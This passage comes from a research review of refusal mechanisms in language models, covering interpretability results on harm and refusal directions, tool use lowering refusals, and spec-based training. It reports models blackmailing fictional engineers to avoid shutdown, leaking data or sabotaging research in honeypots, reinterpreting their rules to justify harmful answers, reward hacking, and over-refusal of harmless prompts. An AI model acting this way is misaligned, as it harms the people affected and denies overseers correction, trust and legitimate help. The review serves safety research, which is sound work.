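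The objection weakens the half of the result that concerns the refusal direction. The model already answered "No" about the cake, so a general push towards "No" could have hidden a change in its judgement. When the question was about a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". It is unlikely that the model now considered bombs harmless, so the direction was probably just favouring the word "No". Neutral answers such as "red" and "blue" would make a better test. The result for the harm direction is less open to this objection, because the model moved away from "No".

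However, that result has been hard to reproduce in some models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% at first but none in a repeat that matched the size of the intervention to that of a random direction.

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, it can give the same wrong answer because it doesn't represent a request as harmful, or because it represents the harm but doesn't refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that these two faults need opposite remedies. The first needs more or better safety data, and the second needs a repair to how the model uses the information. Refusal rates cannot distinguish the two faults. The researchers tried to do so with an internal classifier but withdrew the attempt, partly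 because their evidence for it was only correlational.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as missing information or a lack of ability. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These include refusals of hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, and requests that treat the model as a person, as well as mistaken refusals of harmless prompts.

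In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these 11 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals based on missing information or ability. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on a balanced set of 200 prompts. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until the model refused almost everything. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model declined, for example by citing a policy or asking for more detail.

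The similar effects are not very surprising, because different directions can each partly overlap with a common refusal direction. If two directions each have a cosine of 0.5 with it, adding either one also moves the activations along the common direction by half the amount added. Adding enough of either one will then produce refusals. Where possible, Joad and colleagues chose strengths that made the model refuse at least 90% of harmful prompts, so refusal rates in the main comparisons were close to the maximum.

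When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. They also broke the activations into smaller features and found a core that many kinds of refusal share, along with features specific to certain kinds. These results fit the idea that different reasons and cues feed into a partly shared mechanism for declining. If so, the shared mechanism would not reveal why the model declined, because it would be active whether the model was responding to a missing credential or a missing attachment.

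### What refusal depends on in OLMo-3

In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson worked in the other direction, tracing the refusal back to the information it depends on. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B because its developer has released versions from many stages of training.

These versions show that the model could represent moral content long before it learned to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson estimated three moral directions by comparing neutral passages with ones that had moral content, such as someone returning extra change to a cashier. By the end of pretraining, these directions had almost stopped changing. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them there. The refusal direction was mostly new. Its cosine with the nearest equivalent in the pretrained model was only 0.155, about twice the value expected by chance.

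The question is whether training connected this new refusal mechanism to the moral knowledge the model already had. To find out, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of requests. The paper illustrates them with a request for help embezzling from an employer and a request for help handling the employer's money honestly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both requests and record the activations.
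2. Copy activations from one run into the other, just before the model starts its answer, and measure the change in its score on the refusal direction.
3. Repeat this, but copy only the part of the activations that lies along the k strongest moral directions.
4. Divide the second change by the first.

The result is the share of the effect that those k directions carry:

R(k) = change from copying k moral directions / change from copying everything.

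Reblitz-Richardson calculated the same share for moral judgement, using a direction that separates the model's approving verdicts from its disapproving ones.

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on refusal | Share of the effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying the harm direction alone gave 0.33 for refusal, slightly more than copying all 16 moral directions together. Copying random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusals respond to a narrow harm signal and depend little on the model's wider moral representation.

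The negative half of that conclusion has better support than the positive half. If the harm direction accounts for a third of the effect, most of the rest comes from something the experiment does not identify, which could be another aspect of harm, the topic, or the wording. The harm direction also comes from comparing paired requests, and words like "embezzle" appear in only one request of such a pair, so some of the harm signal may reflect vocabulary.

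The sample of 42 pairs is also small. It consists of 23 original pairs and the 19 of 48 newly written pairs that passed a screening test. In the new pairs alone, the refusal curve had a similar shape, but its confidence interval touched zero. A direct comparison of how much refusal and judgement depend on moral content gave a difference of 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that resolving this difference would take about 140 pairs.

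All of these figures describe a score inside the model, not its answers. OLMo-3 rarely refused the kind of request the experiment is about. On a scale of five financial requests, from setting a budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale, it refused only about 17% of the worst. In another check, suppressing the refusal direction at one layer unexpectedly raised refusals of harmful requests from 62% to 78%, and suppressing the judgement direction raised them to 74%. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether the rise to 74% means that moral judgement does feed into refusal after all or that the intervention disturbed something nearby.

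### A different result in Llama

Llama-3.1-8B showed a different pattern. When Reblitz-Richardson copied activations at layer 12, the moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of that on judgement. The harm direction alone accounted for 0.59. Llama's refusals therefore seem to use much of the moral content that its judgements use. Suppressing refusal also cut Llama's accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, but hardly changed OLMo-3's.

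The results depend on the layer tested. At layer 12, OLMo-3's figures were 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgement, a much smaller gap than in the main experiment at layer 16. The test did not work properly on Llama at layer 16, because removing harmful content there no longer had a consistent effect on its refusal score. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that Llama's decision is already fixed by that layer. An evaluator who looked only at layer 16 might have wrongly concluded that harm had no influence on Llama's refusals.

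The results for two other models fall in between. In Qwen2.5-7B, refusal depended on more than the harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show how much more. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction was closer to harm than to other moral content, but this is only a correlation. The finding that refusal depends on a narrow signal rests on a causal test of one model, and the closest comparison had the opposite result. The models differ in developer, data and training, so nobody knows which difference explains the different results.

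### Is a narrow harm signal a shortcut?

Reblitz-Richardson calls alignment shallow when refusal depends on a small harm signal, and suggests that deeper alignment would connect refusal to more of the model's moral knowledge. But likely harm is often the right reason to refuse, and using less information is a fault only if the missing information should change the decision. A model that declines to help a man sedate his wife because she could be hurt does not also need to consider loyalty or fairness.

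A harm signal should sometimes depend on context. A signal for dangerous activity could be equally strong whether or not a server's owner has agreed to an attack, and it might not change when a rule is unjust, as in Pattison and colleagues' cases. A harm signal that doesn't vary with these facts would be a shortcut in such cases, even if it worked perfectly for questions about poisons.

What the signal responds to matters more than how narrow it is. If it is strong for the man's calmly worded question about sedatives and weak for a question about killing a Python process, it tracks harm reasonably well. If the reverse is true, it tracks vocabulary, and tying refusal more closely to it would make the model worse. Kwon found that refusals depended more on harm than on alarming wording, which is mildly reassuring, though the finding concerned behaviour rather than this signal.

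A broad connection also has risks. If refusal depends on everything the model represents as morally relevant, the model might refuse to help with legal and harmless tasks, such as writing a cold letter to a relative, because it represents them as wrong. Researchers would need to test both patterns on cases like these before calling either one better.

### Tool interfaces as a cue

Many models can now use software tools to send emails, query databases or move money. A harmful request is at least as serious when the model can carry it out, so the presence of tools alone should never make refusal less likely. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) found that the presence of tools does make refusal less likely.

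Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open models the harmful requests from AgentHarm, a test of whether models will misuse tools. They kept the requests the same but changed the situation in steps. First, in ordinary conversation, the model had no tools and had to answer in prose. Next, a system prompt described it as an autonomous assistant with tools, although none were available. The researchers then made the tools visible but still told the model to answer in prose. They did this with two system prompts, a milder one and one that also told the model to use tools where possible. Finally, they told it to act.

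| Model | Conversation | Assistant prompt, no tools | Tools visible, milder prompt | Tools visible, stronger prompt | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 64% | 61% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 74% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 73% | 30% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 85% | 78% |
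| Gemma-4-31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 100% | 98% | 89% | 83% | 79% |

Just showing the models the tools lowered refusal rates in all eight, even though they still had to answer in prose. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 94% to 40% with the stronger prompt and to 55% with the milder one. The 55% figure is the better estimate of the effect of the tools alone, because the stronger prompt also contradicts the instruction to write prose. But the stronger prompt without tools did not lower Llama's refusal rate, so the prompt alone does not explain the drop.

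A difference in grading complicates the comparison. A language model judged refusals when there were no tools, while a program checked for harmful tool calls when there were. The eight models also refused between 23% and 61% of the harmless requests in conversation, according to Rodríguez and colleagues' breakdown, so some of the drop may reflect a lower tendency to refuse anything. On the full set of requests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 7.5% in a single exchange with tools but 32% when it could work through the task over several turns. The other models' rates changed by about seven percentage points at most.

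### Harm stays readable when refusal falls

The models might have refused less with tools because the tools made the harm harder to detect. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues estimated a harm direction from conversations and applied it to prompts with tools. The direction ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one between 76% and 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A direction estimated from prompts with tools worked about as well on conversations. Information about harm was therefore still present inside the models when they had tools, though it was slightly harder to read.

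However, the models did not represent harm in quite the same way in the two settings. The cosine between the two harm directions was between 0.22 and 0.71, whereas two estimates from the same setting had a cosine of at least 0.94. The neurons that contributed also differed. In the seven models with a conventional architecture, switching off the neurons most important in one setting lowered the harm score there more than switching off those most important in the other setting. The same test on attention heads, which move information between tokens, gave mixed results.

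Rodríguez and colleagues then compared requests with similar harm scores. In conversation, the models refused even requests with low scores, but with tools they mostly refused only when the score was fairly high. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, the refusal rate was between 43 and 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation. The tools seemed to raise the amount of harm needed to trigger a refusal.

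This is good evidence that the models did not simply fail to detect the harm, but weaker evidence for a higher threshold. The comparison assumes that a given score means the same thing in both settings, which is doubtful when the two harm directions differ so much. Rodríguez and colleagues used harm scores because most models refused too consistently in conversation for a refusal direction to be estimated there. Where they could estimate a refusal direction, it was closely aligned with the harm direction, so a harm score may partly measure refusal.

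A smaller experiment tested refusals that depend on missing authorisation. The system prompt told the models not to disclose private information to unauthorised recipients, and the user asked them to make such a disclosure. In 250 scenarios, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99.6% of the time in conversation and 0.4% with tools. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 86% to zero, Gemma-4-12B's fell only from 56% to 48%, and gpt-oss-20b's showed no clear change. In every model, the activations for private disclosures were still almost perfectly separable from those for harmless messages.

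For the models with large drops, this is some of the clearest evidence of a shortcut. The reason to refuse was in the prompt and readable in the activations, yet the model did not refuse when the interface changed. Rodríguez and colleagues could not determine which stage of training caused this. A plausible cause is that most refusal examples are conversations, while most examples with tools reward the model for using them. A developer could test this by adding training examples in which the model has tools but should refuse, along with harmless tasks that it should complete.

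### Training the two directions together

If a model represents harm but does not refuse, one could try to strengthen the connection between harm and refusal directly. Chua, Wu and colleagues (July 2026) present a method for this in *HARC*. They found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned in the middle layers but separated in the later ones. Some disguised requests produced a high harm score but a low refusal score. Others hid the harm at first, but it became detectable once the model had started writing its harmful answer.

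HARC therefore trains the model at both points. For a harmful prompt, let p_harm be the cosine between the activations at the end of the request and the harm direction, and let p_ref be the corresponding cosine for refusal at the end of the prompt. The loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is a target value. The loss disappears only when both cosines reach m. For a harmless prompt, it is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), which pushes both down to zero or below. A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the response. Other terms train the model to write a refusal to harmful prompts and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the original. The directions shift during training, so Chua and colleagues estimate them again at intervals.

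The method cut the average success rate of four kinds of attack to about 21% of its original level in both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Over-refusal also fell, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything.

The formula contains no term that makes refusal depend on harm. It raises both scores on prompts the developer has labelled harmful and lowers both on the rest, so the model learns only that the two scores go together in that data. Chua and colleagues estimated the original directions from 300 harmful prompts in AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from a collection of ordinary chats, which differ in style as well as harm. HARC could therefore reinforce a response to style along with the response to harm. It also treats harm as sufficient for refusal, which would be wrong for the security firm whose client has agreed to an attack. It seems best suited to a model that already represents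 the right reason for refusing but does not act on it.

### What an internal test adds

An internal test can help a developer to choose between remedies when a behavioural test has found a fault:

| Request | Harm score | Response | Likely fault | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | High | Helps | Represents the harm but does not refuse | Add refusals in the setting where it failed |
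| Harmful | Low | Helps | Does not recognise the harm | Add harmful requests with more varied wording |
| Harmless | Low | Refuses | Something other than harm triggers refusal | Find the cue and add harmless prompts that contain it |
| Harmless | High | Refuses | Mistakes the request for a harmful one | Add matched harmful and harmless requests on the topic |

In the invented crossed test, a credible credential made Model B much more likely to help with theft. If the harm score is the same with and without the credential, the credential probably acts on the step from harm to refusal. If the score falls too, the credential seems to make the model rate the theft as less harmful. To test the explanation causally, the developer can then copy the harm component from the version without the credential into the version with it and count how many refusals return in the model's actual answers.

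The direction has to match the reason in the norm. For the security assistant, the developer needs a direction for authorisation as well as one for harm. To estimate the authorisation direction, the developer should compare two sets of prompts that contain the same requests, one set with valid permission and the other with invalid permission. The permission line should appear equally often in both sets, because a direction estimated from prompts with and without the line would only detect whether the line is present.

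A refusal direction should also predict kinds of refusals that were not used to estimate it. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) tested this by estimating a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, leaving out everything about suicide and self-harm, and then checking whether it predicted refusals when users disclosed suicidal thoughts.

The developer should compare interventions with random directions of the same size. Reblitz-Richardson found that GPT-OSS's refusal score moved steadily towards helping as the researchers put stronger arguments for helping into its reasoning. But scores along about one in five random directions moved just as far, so the shift was weak evidence about refusal. The developer should also test several layers and token positions, and estimate the directions again after any further training, since Nguyen and colleagues found that the training method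 can change how a model computes its refusals.

Most outside evaluators have no access to a commercial model's activations, so they have to rely on behavioural tests.

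## Teaching the reason along with the refusal

Most repairs so far deal with one cue at a time, and only after someone has found it. Teaching the model why it should refuse might work more broadly. If a model has already learned that dose refusals exist to stop people getting hurt, it may learn a rule about harm from the medication prompts more easily than a rule about the missing pharmacist line.

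### Explanations before demonstrations

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested this idea by putting the explanations first. A Model Spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants its model to behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. The method has three steps:

1. Write a spec that gives the reasons for the intended behaviour.
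2. Generate many varied documents that discuss the spec, and train the pretrained model on them as ordinary text.
3. Fine-tune the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour.

In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Those preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or no wider value. Before this fine-tuning, one copy had been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. After fine-tuning, the affordability model preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the America model took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

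The cheese conversations play the same role as the medication prompts, and the documents seem to have determined which of the rules that fit those conversations the models learned. But documents full of American values could make a model more pro-American on their own. Li and colleagues checked this with models trained on the documents and general chats but not on the cheese conversations. These models showed the values less strongly, which suggests that the documents affected what the other models learned from the cheese conversations.

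That extra effect is hard to reproduce. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on six models. In three, the America documents had a larger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. In two, the affordability documents and the cheese conversations together did no better than the cheese conversations alone. The repeat was approximate because some original data and scoring code was unavailable. Still, the cheese experiment is better evidence that documents can change a model's values than that they can change what it learns from ambiguous examples.

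Baines and colleagues got a clearer positive result in an invented setting where a model assigns crews to trading runs. The model could follow a charter of rules about qualifications and fair turns, or pick the cheapest crew. In all 8,192 demonstrations, both policies chose the same crew. On test cases where the policies disagreed, a model trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So training on documents can determine which of two rules a model follows when both fit the demonstrations equally well.

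The effect was much weaker once the demonstrations broke the tie. When the researchers replaced 164 of them (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, charter-following fell from 90% to 13%. This fits the 1,000-prompt example, where a few separating prompts also mattered. Developers who can write separating examples should therefore do so, and rely on explanations only for cases that nobody thought to demonstrate. Even in those cases, the benefit varied by model. For two charter rules that appeared only in the documents, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

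### A model that learns it may be replaced

Li and colleagues also tested agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own chooses a harmful act to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can leak data or put an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. Each demonstration was a single short exchange.

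| Training | Harmful acts, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful acts, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a strong baseline. It copies the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about its written policies before it answers.

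For Qwen3, the advantage of the documents depended on the number of demonstrations. With up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, the rate fell to nearly zero with or without the documents. The documents mostly reduced the amount of data needed, since with them the model reached a given rate with about a tenth as many of these demonstrations. That comparison used one training run per setting. The documents were also closer to the test than the conversations were, because both the spec and the test were largely about self-preservation.

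A longer spec may also work better simply because it covers more. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one added detailed subrules of about the same length as the explanations. Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful acts, so some of the benefit probably comes from covering more. Explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules in reducing what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own rules to justify a harmful act. In Qwen2.5, this occurred in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. For refusals, this may be the more important benefit, because a model needs to interpret its rule correctly when a familiar cue is misleading.

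### Reasons inside the demonstrations

Explanations can also go into the demonstrations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after Claude 4 models blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers measured misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4 with three honeypots, scenarios that give the model an opportunity to do wrong, one each for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

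They first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the responses with extra system prompt instructions to act openly, oppose deception and acknowledge uncertainty, and removed these instructions before training. The new responses more often included discussion of the model's ethics and values, and training on the best set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

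The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets, so the 12-point difference comes from the rest of the response. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning, but the extra prompt may also have changed what the assistant did. In one sample response, it planned to document the problem and raise its objections through proper channels, which shows the model what to do as well as why.

Training on 3 million tokens from a data set called "difficult advice", in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. It took about 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts to achieve the same. Claude had rewritten each "difficult advice" response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in its context. Without that rewriting, conversations on the same subject only reduced the rate to 19%, hardly better than no training.

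In another experiment, training on a large collection of texts about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AIs, also cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it did not conflict with what the model had learned from the documents.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4's behavior after its original safety training depended on a context cue. The model sabotaged research less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name, although the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong. The researchers suggest that in unfamiliar situations the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining to expect from AI characters, many of whom come from science fiction.

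### Why training data unlike the test is better evidence

A model that trains on honeypots and then passes a honeypot test might have learned only to behave well whenever an email mentions both a shutdown and an embarrassing secret. The advice conversations contain no tools and no threat to the AI, so a cue learned from them would mostly be missing from the honeypots. Any improvement on the honeypots must come from something the two share, and the ethical reasons are the most obvious candidate.

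Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes:

odds of norm after a good result = odds before × P(good result | norm) / P(good result | shortcut).

Suppose a model that learned the norm would do well 90% of the time on any test. A model that learned a shortcut might also do well 90% of the time on a test that resembles its training data, but only 10% of the time on one that doesn't. A good result on the similar test would then leave the odds that the model learned the norm unchanged (0.9/0.9 = 1), while a good result on the dissimilar test would multiply them by nine (0.9/0.1).

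Anthropic's released models give some support to this reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The models differ in other ways too, but training on the test still made the test much less useful for finding the remaining problems.

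Someone training refusals could copy the advice design, though none of these studies did. In a training example, a pharmacist might ask the model how to decide whether to give a stranger information about doses, and the response would discuss likely harm, credentials and what to do when they conflict. The test would use direct requests from patients and strangers. It would also need harmless requests, because otherwise a good result could reflect general caution.

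Kutasov and colleagues also added tool definitions and more complex system prompts to training that consisted mostly of harmful chat requests. The model never needed the tools, but its honeypot scores improved slightly faster with these additions. The same change might help with models that refuse less when they have tools, but this experiment did not measure refusals with tools.

### Where the documents had little effect

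Two months before *Model Spec Midtraining*, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported largely negative results. The researchers trained one version of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well in difficult situations. They trained a second version on documents about AIs that chose badly, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training on maths, code and similar tasks.

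The effect of the documents mostly disappeared as the tests became less like them. On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the versions still ranked in the expected order. On most tests of chat behaviour, the versions with good and bad examples scored about the same, and on one chat test the version with bad examples behaved better. On tasks where the model used tools, all three versions had similar averages.

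The OpenAI result conflicts less with Li and colleagues' results than it seems to. OpenAI's documents described AIs' choices and some of the motives behind them, but did not explain a spec. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the model never saw demonstrations that the documents could help it interpret. Li and colleagues found that documents alone were much less effective than documents followed by demonstrations. The OpenAI result is still a good reason not to expect documents alone to protect a model through long training on other things.

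In June, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind tried both stages on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers wrote a list of good traits, midtrained the model on generated documents about a Gemini that had them, and fine-tuned it on chats that demonstrated them. Chat fine-tuning improved results on all four safety tests, all of which differed from the training chats. Midtraining improved results on most of the tests and often added to the benefit of the chats. But it worked only after weeks of failed attempts, which frequently damaged the model's other abilities. For a developer who can run only one stage, these results favour fine-tuning on good chat examples.

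In the chats, the team gave the model reasonable examples of asking for clarification when a request was unclear, but it began asking for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" According to the researchers, a data set full of "if X then Y" can teach "always do Y". Refusals that come with explanations carry the same risk. If every explanation about harm ends in a refusal, the model may learn to find harm everywhere, so the data also needs examples in which the model considers the possible harm, finds little and helps.

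### When rewards contradict the reasons

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested whether teaching reasons helps refusals survive later training that rewards compliance. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-20b, each on a different constitution with the same five rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm. The bare version gave no reason for the rules. In the assigned version, the rules bound the model because the constitution assigned them. The value-grounded version derived the other rules from a commitment to American interests. All three models were trained on documents and demonstrations with reasoning, and with reinforcement learning scored against their constitution.

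The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests written as maths problems, and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain language. In the original gpt-oss-20b, harmful answers to new requests in the maths format rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. The rate in the models trained on constitutions was 60% by then, but reached about the same level as the original's after 120 steps. The delay was about as long in a model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm, so that rule did not cause it.

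The reason given for the rules made little difference. All three kinds of model became about equally harmful, and no version was consistently better on other tests. Each constitution had only one training run, so small differences would be weak evidence.

This is good evidence that a constitution cannot make up for a reward that directly contradicts it, and Kutasov and colleagues do not present their methods as a substitute for good rewards. It is a weaker test of whether the right reason helps. The value-grounded constitution's reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That is a reason to protect a reputation, and it doesn't help the model decide which requests would hurt someone. A constitution that explained the harm itself might have worked better, though probably not for long against a reward for ignoring it.

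More worrying, the models with constitutions argued in their written reasoning that their rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". After the same training, the original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers. Value-grounded rules did not reduce such arguments, whereas Li and colleagues had found that explained values reduced policy misuse. The results probably differ because the training here rewarded the answers that such arguments led to.

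### Evidence from refusals

Apart from Khursheed and colleagues' maths requests, these experiments mostly measured conduct other than refusal, such as blackmail, sabotage and choosing crews, so the results may not carry over to refusals. A model can pass a honeypot by doing nothing, but to follow a norm for refusals it must also help when the reason to refuse is absent.

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of including reasons in refusal training. They trained three base models on 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts, with or without written reasoning before the response. They also tried preference training without written reasoning. Preference training teaches a model to favour one response over another. StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak contain harmful requests, many disguised.

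| Model and training | Over-refusal | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain | 59.6% | 34.3% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | 42.8% | 6.7% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 34.4% | 1.2% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, plain | 36.0% | 31.0% | 44.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, with reasoning | 0.8% | 7.9% | 38.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, preference | 31.6% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
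| Qwen3-8B, plain | 62.4% | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 24.0% | 4.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference | 32.0% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models and also reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT. This is encouraging, because simply making a model more or less willing to refuse would normally improve one and worsen the other. On WildJailbreak, reasoning made little difference, and preference training without reasoning did much better. That comparison is less exact because preference training used a different set of examples.

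Training with reasoning may help without teaching the model the reason for refusing, because the model also writes out its reasoning during the test, which gives it more steps to work out what the user wants. Nguyen and colleagues also measured over-refusal by phrase matching, so those rates may be too low. Gemma did worse on general-knowledge questions after training with reasoning, scoring roughly 40% to 44%, compared with 53% to 55% after plain training. Inside the models, training with reasoning produced a refusal direction unlike those from the other two methods, and its strength grew gradually across the layers, but refusals computed this way could still depend on a cue.

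Kim and Kim's rationale-only refusals also reduced over-refusal at similar safety, though removing the stock apology could explain much of that. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built 16,000 prompts that look harmful but are not. The target responses go further than a rationale by separating the safe reading of the prompt from the unsafe one, answering the safe reading in detail and explaining the concern about the other.

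They added 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones. In Llama-3-8B, the share of acceptable responses rose from 57.4% to 98.8% on their own harmless test prompts and from 44.6% to 64.7% on another collection. A version for reasoning models raised the share of safe responses to one set of harmful prompts from 17.1% to 100%.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look that the model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues count a cautious partial answer as a success on both kinds of prompt, so a model that always gave a safe partial answer with a warning could score 100% on both. The baseline was also trained only on general data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of adding sensitive prompts. A better control would be trained on the same 1,300 prompts with direct, helpful answers. A partial answer with a warning may still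 be the best response to an ambiguous question, since it gives an honest user most of what they need.

### Could the stated reason be another learned pattern?

A model can learn when to write an explanation, as it can with any other text. After enough examples, it might write "this could hurt someone" whenever the pharmacist line is missing, much as other models learned to apologise. It would then still be relying on a shortcut, even though its explanation would sound like a norm.

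Several results show that a model can describe or endorse a norm without reliably following it. Baines and colleagues' crew-assigning models described and endorsed the charter about equally often, whether they followed it 90% or 13% of the time. In another of their experiments, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The Gemini team's early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them in conversation.

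Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, such as passing a coding test without solving the problem, as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped this would keep the model from misbehaving more generally once it learned to cheat. The model defended the new view under direct questions, hostile prompts and debate. But after reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale of general misbehaviour, while cheating models that had never trained on the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Jose and Stastny found that documents could create a new association but were less effective at overriding an old one. If the same is true of refusals, a model that already associates "drug" with danger might agree that the word alone doesn't indicate danger and still refuse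 because of it.

Text that looks like reasoning can also accompany opposite decisions. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested OLMo-3-7B, before its assistant training, by starting its responses with one of two forms of "Okay" that differed only in punctuation and spacing. Both forms made its writing more like a reasoning model's. The model gave harmful answers to 42.4% of unsafe requests with one form and 0.2% with the other.

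The advice data is the best evidence against the objection. If Sonnet 4 had learned only to write ethical-sounding advice, its behavior in the honeypots should have changed little. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models that knew more of the constitution blackmailed less. But those models were trained on different amounts and mixtures of documents, so knowledge and behavior may have improved together without one causing the other.

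To settle the matter for refusals, a developer could use the design of the cheese experiment. Two models would train on the same medication prompts, with identical decisions to refuse or help but different explanations. The test would use the two combinations that the training set left out:

| Explanation in training | Father without credentials asks for the highest safe dose | Supposed pharmacist asks how much sedative his wife would fail to notice |
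|---|---|---|
| The dose could seriously hurt someone | Helps | Refuses |
| Only professionals may have this information | Refuses | Helps |

If both models make the same decisions and differ only in the reasons they write, they have learned the explanations as patterns. If each model's decisions match its own row, the explanations have changed the rule it applies. Two more models, trained on the explanations but not on the medication prompts, would show how much of this change comes from the explanations alone.

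Even then, the model with the harm explanation might only have learned to react to words about harm. The developer should therefore also change one fact that affects the danger and leave the rest of the request unchanged. For example, the same number of tablets can be safe or dangerous depending on the strength printed on the box. A model that refuses at the dangerous strength and helps at the safe one is responding to the likely harm. Together with the split in the table, that result would be strong evidence that the explanations had taught a norm. As with any crossed test, the developer would need many drugs and several training runs.

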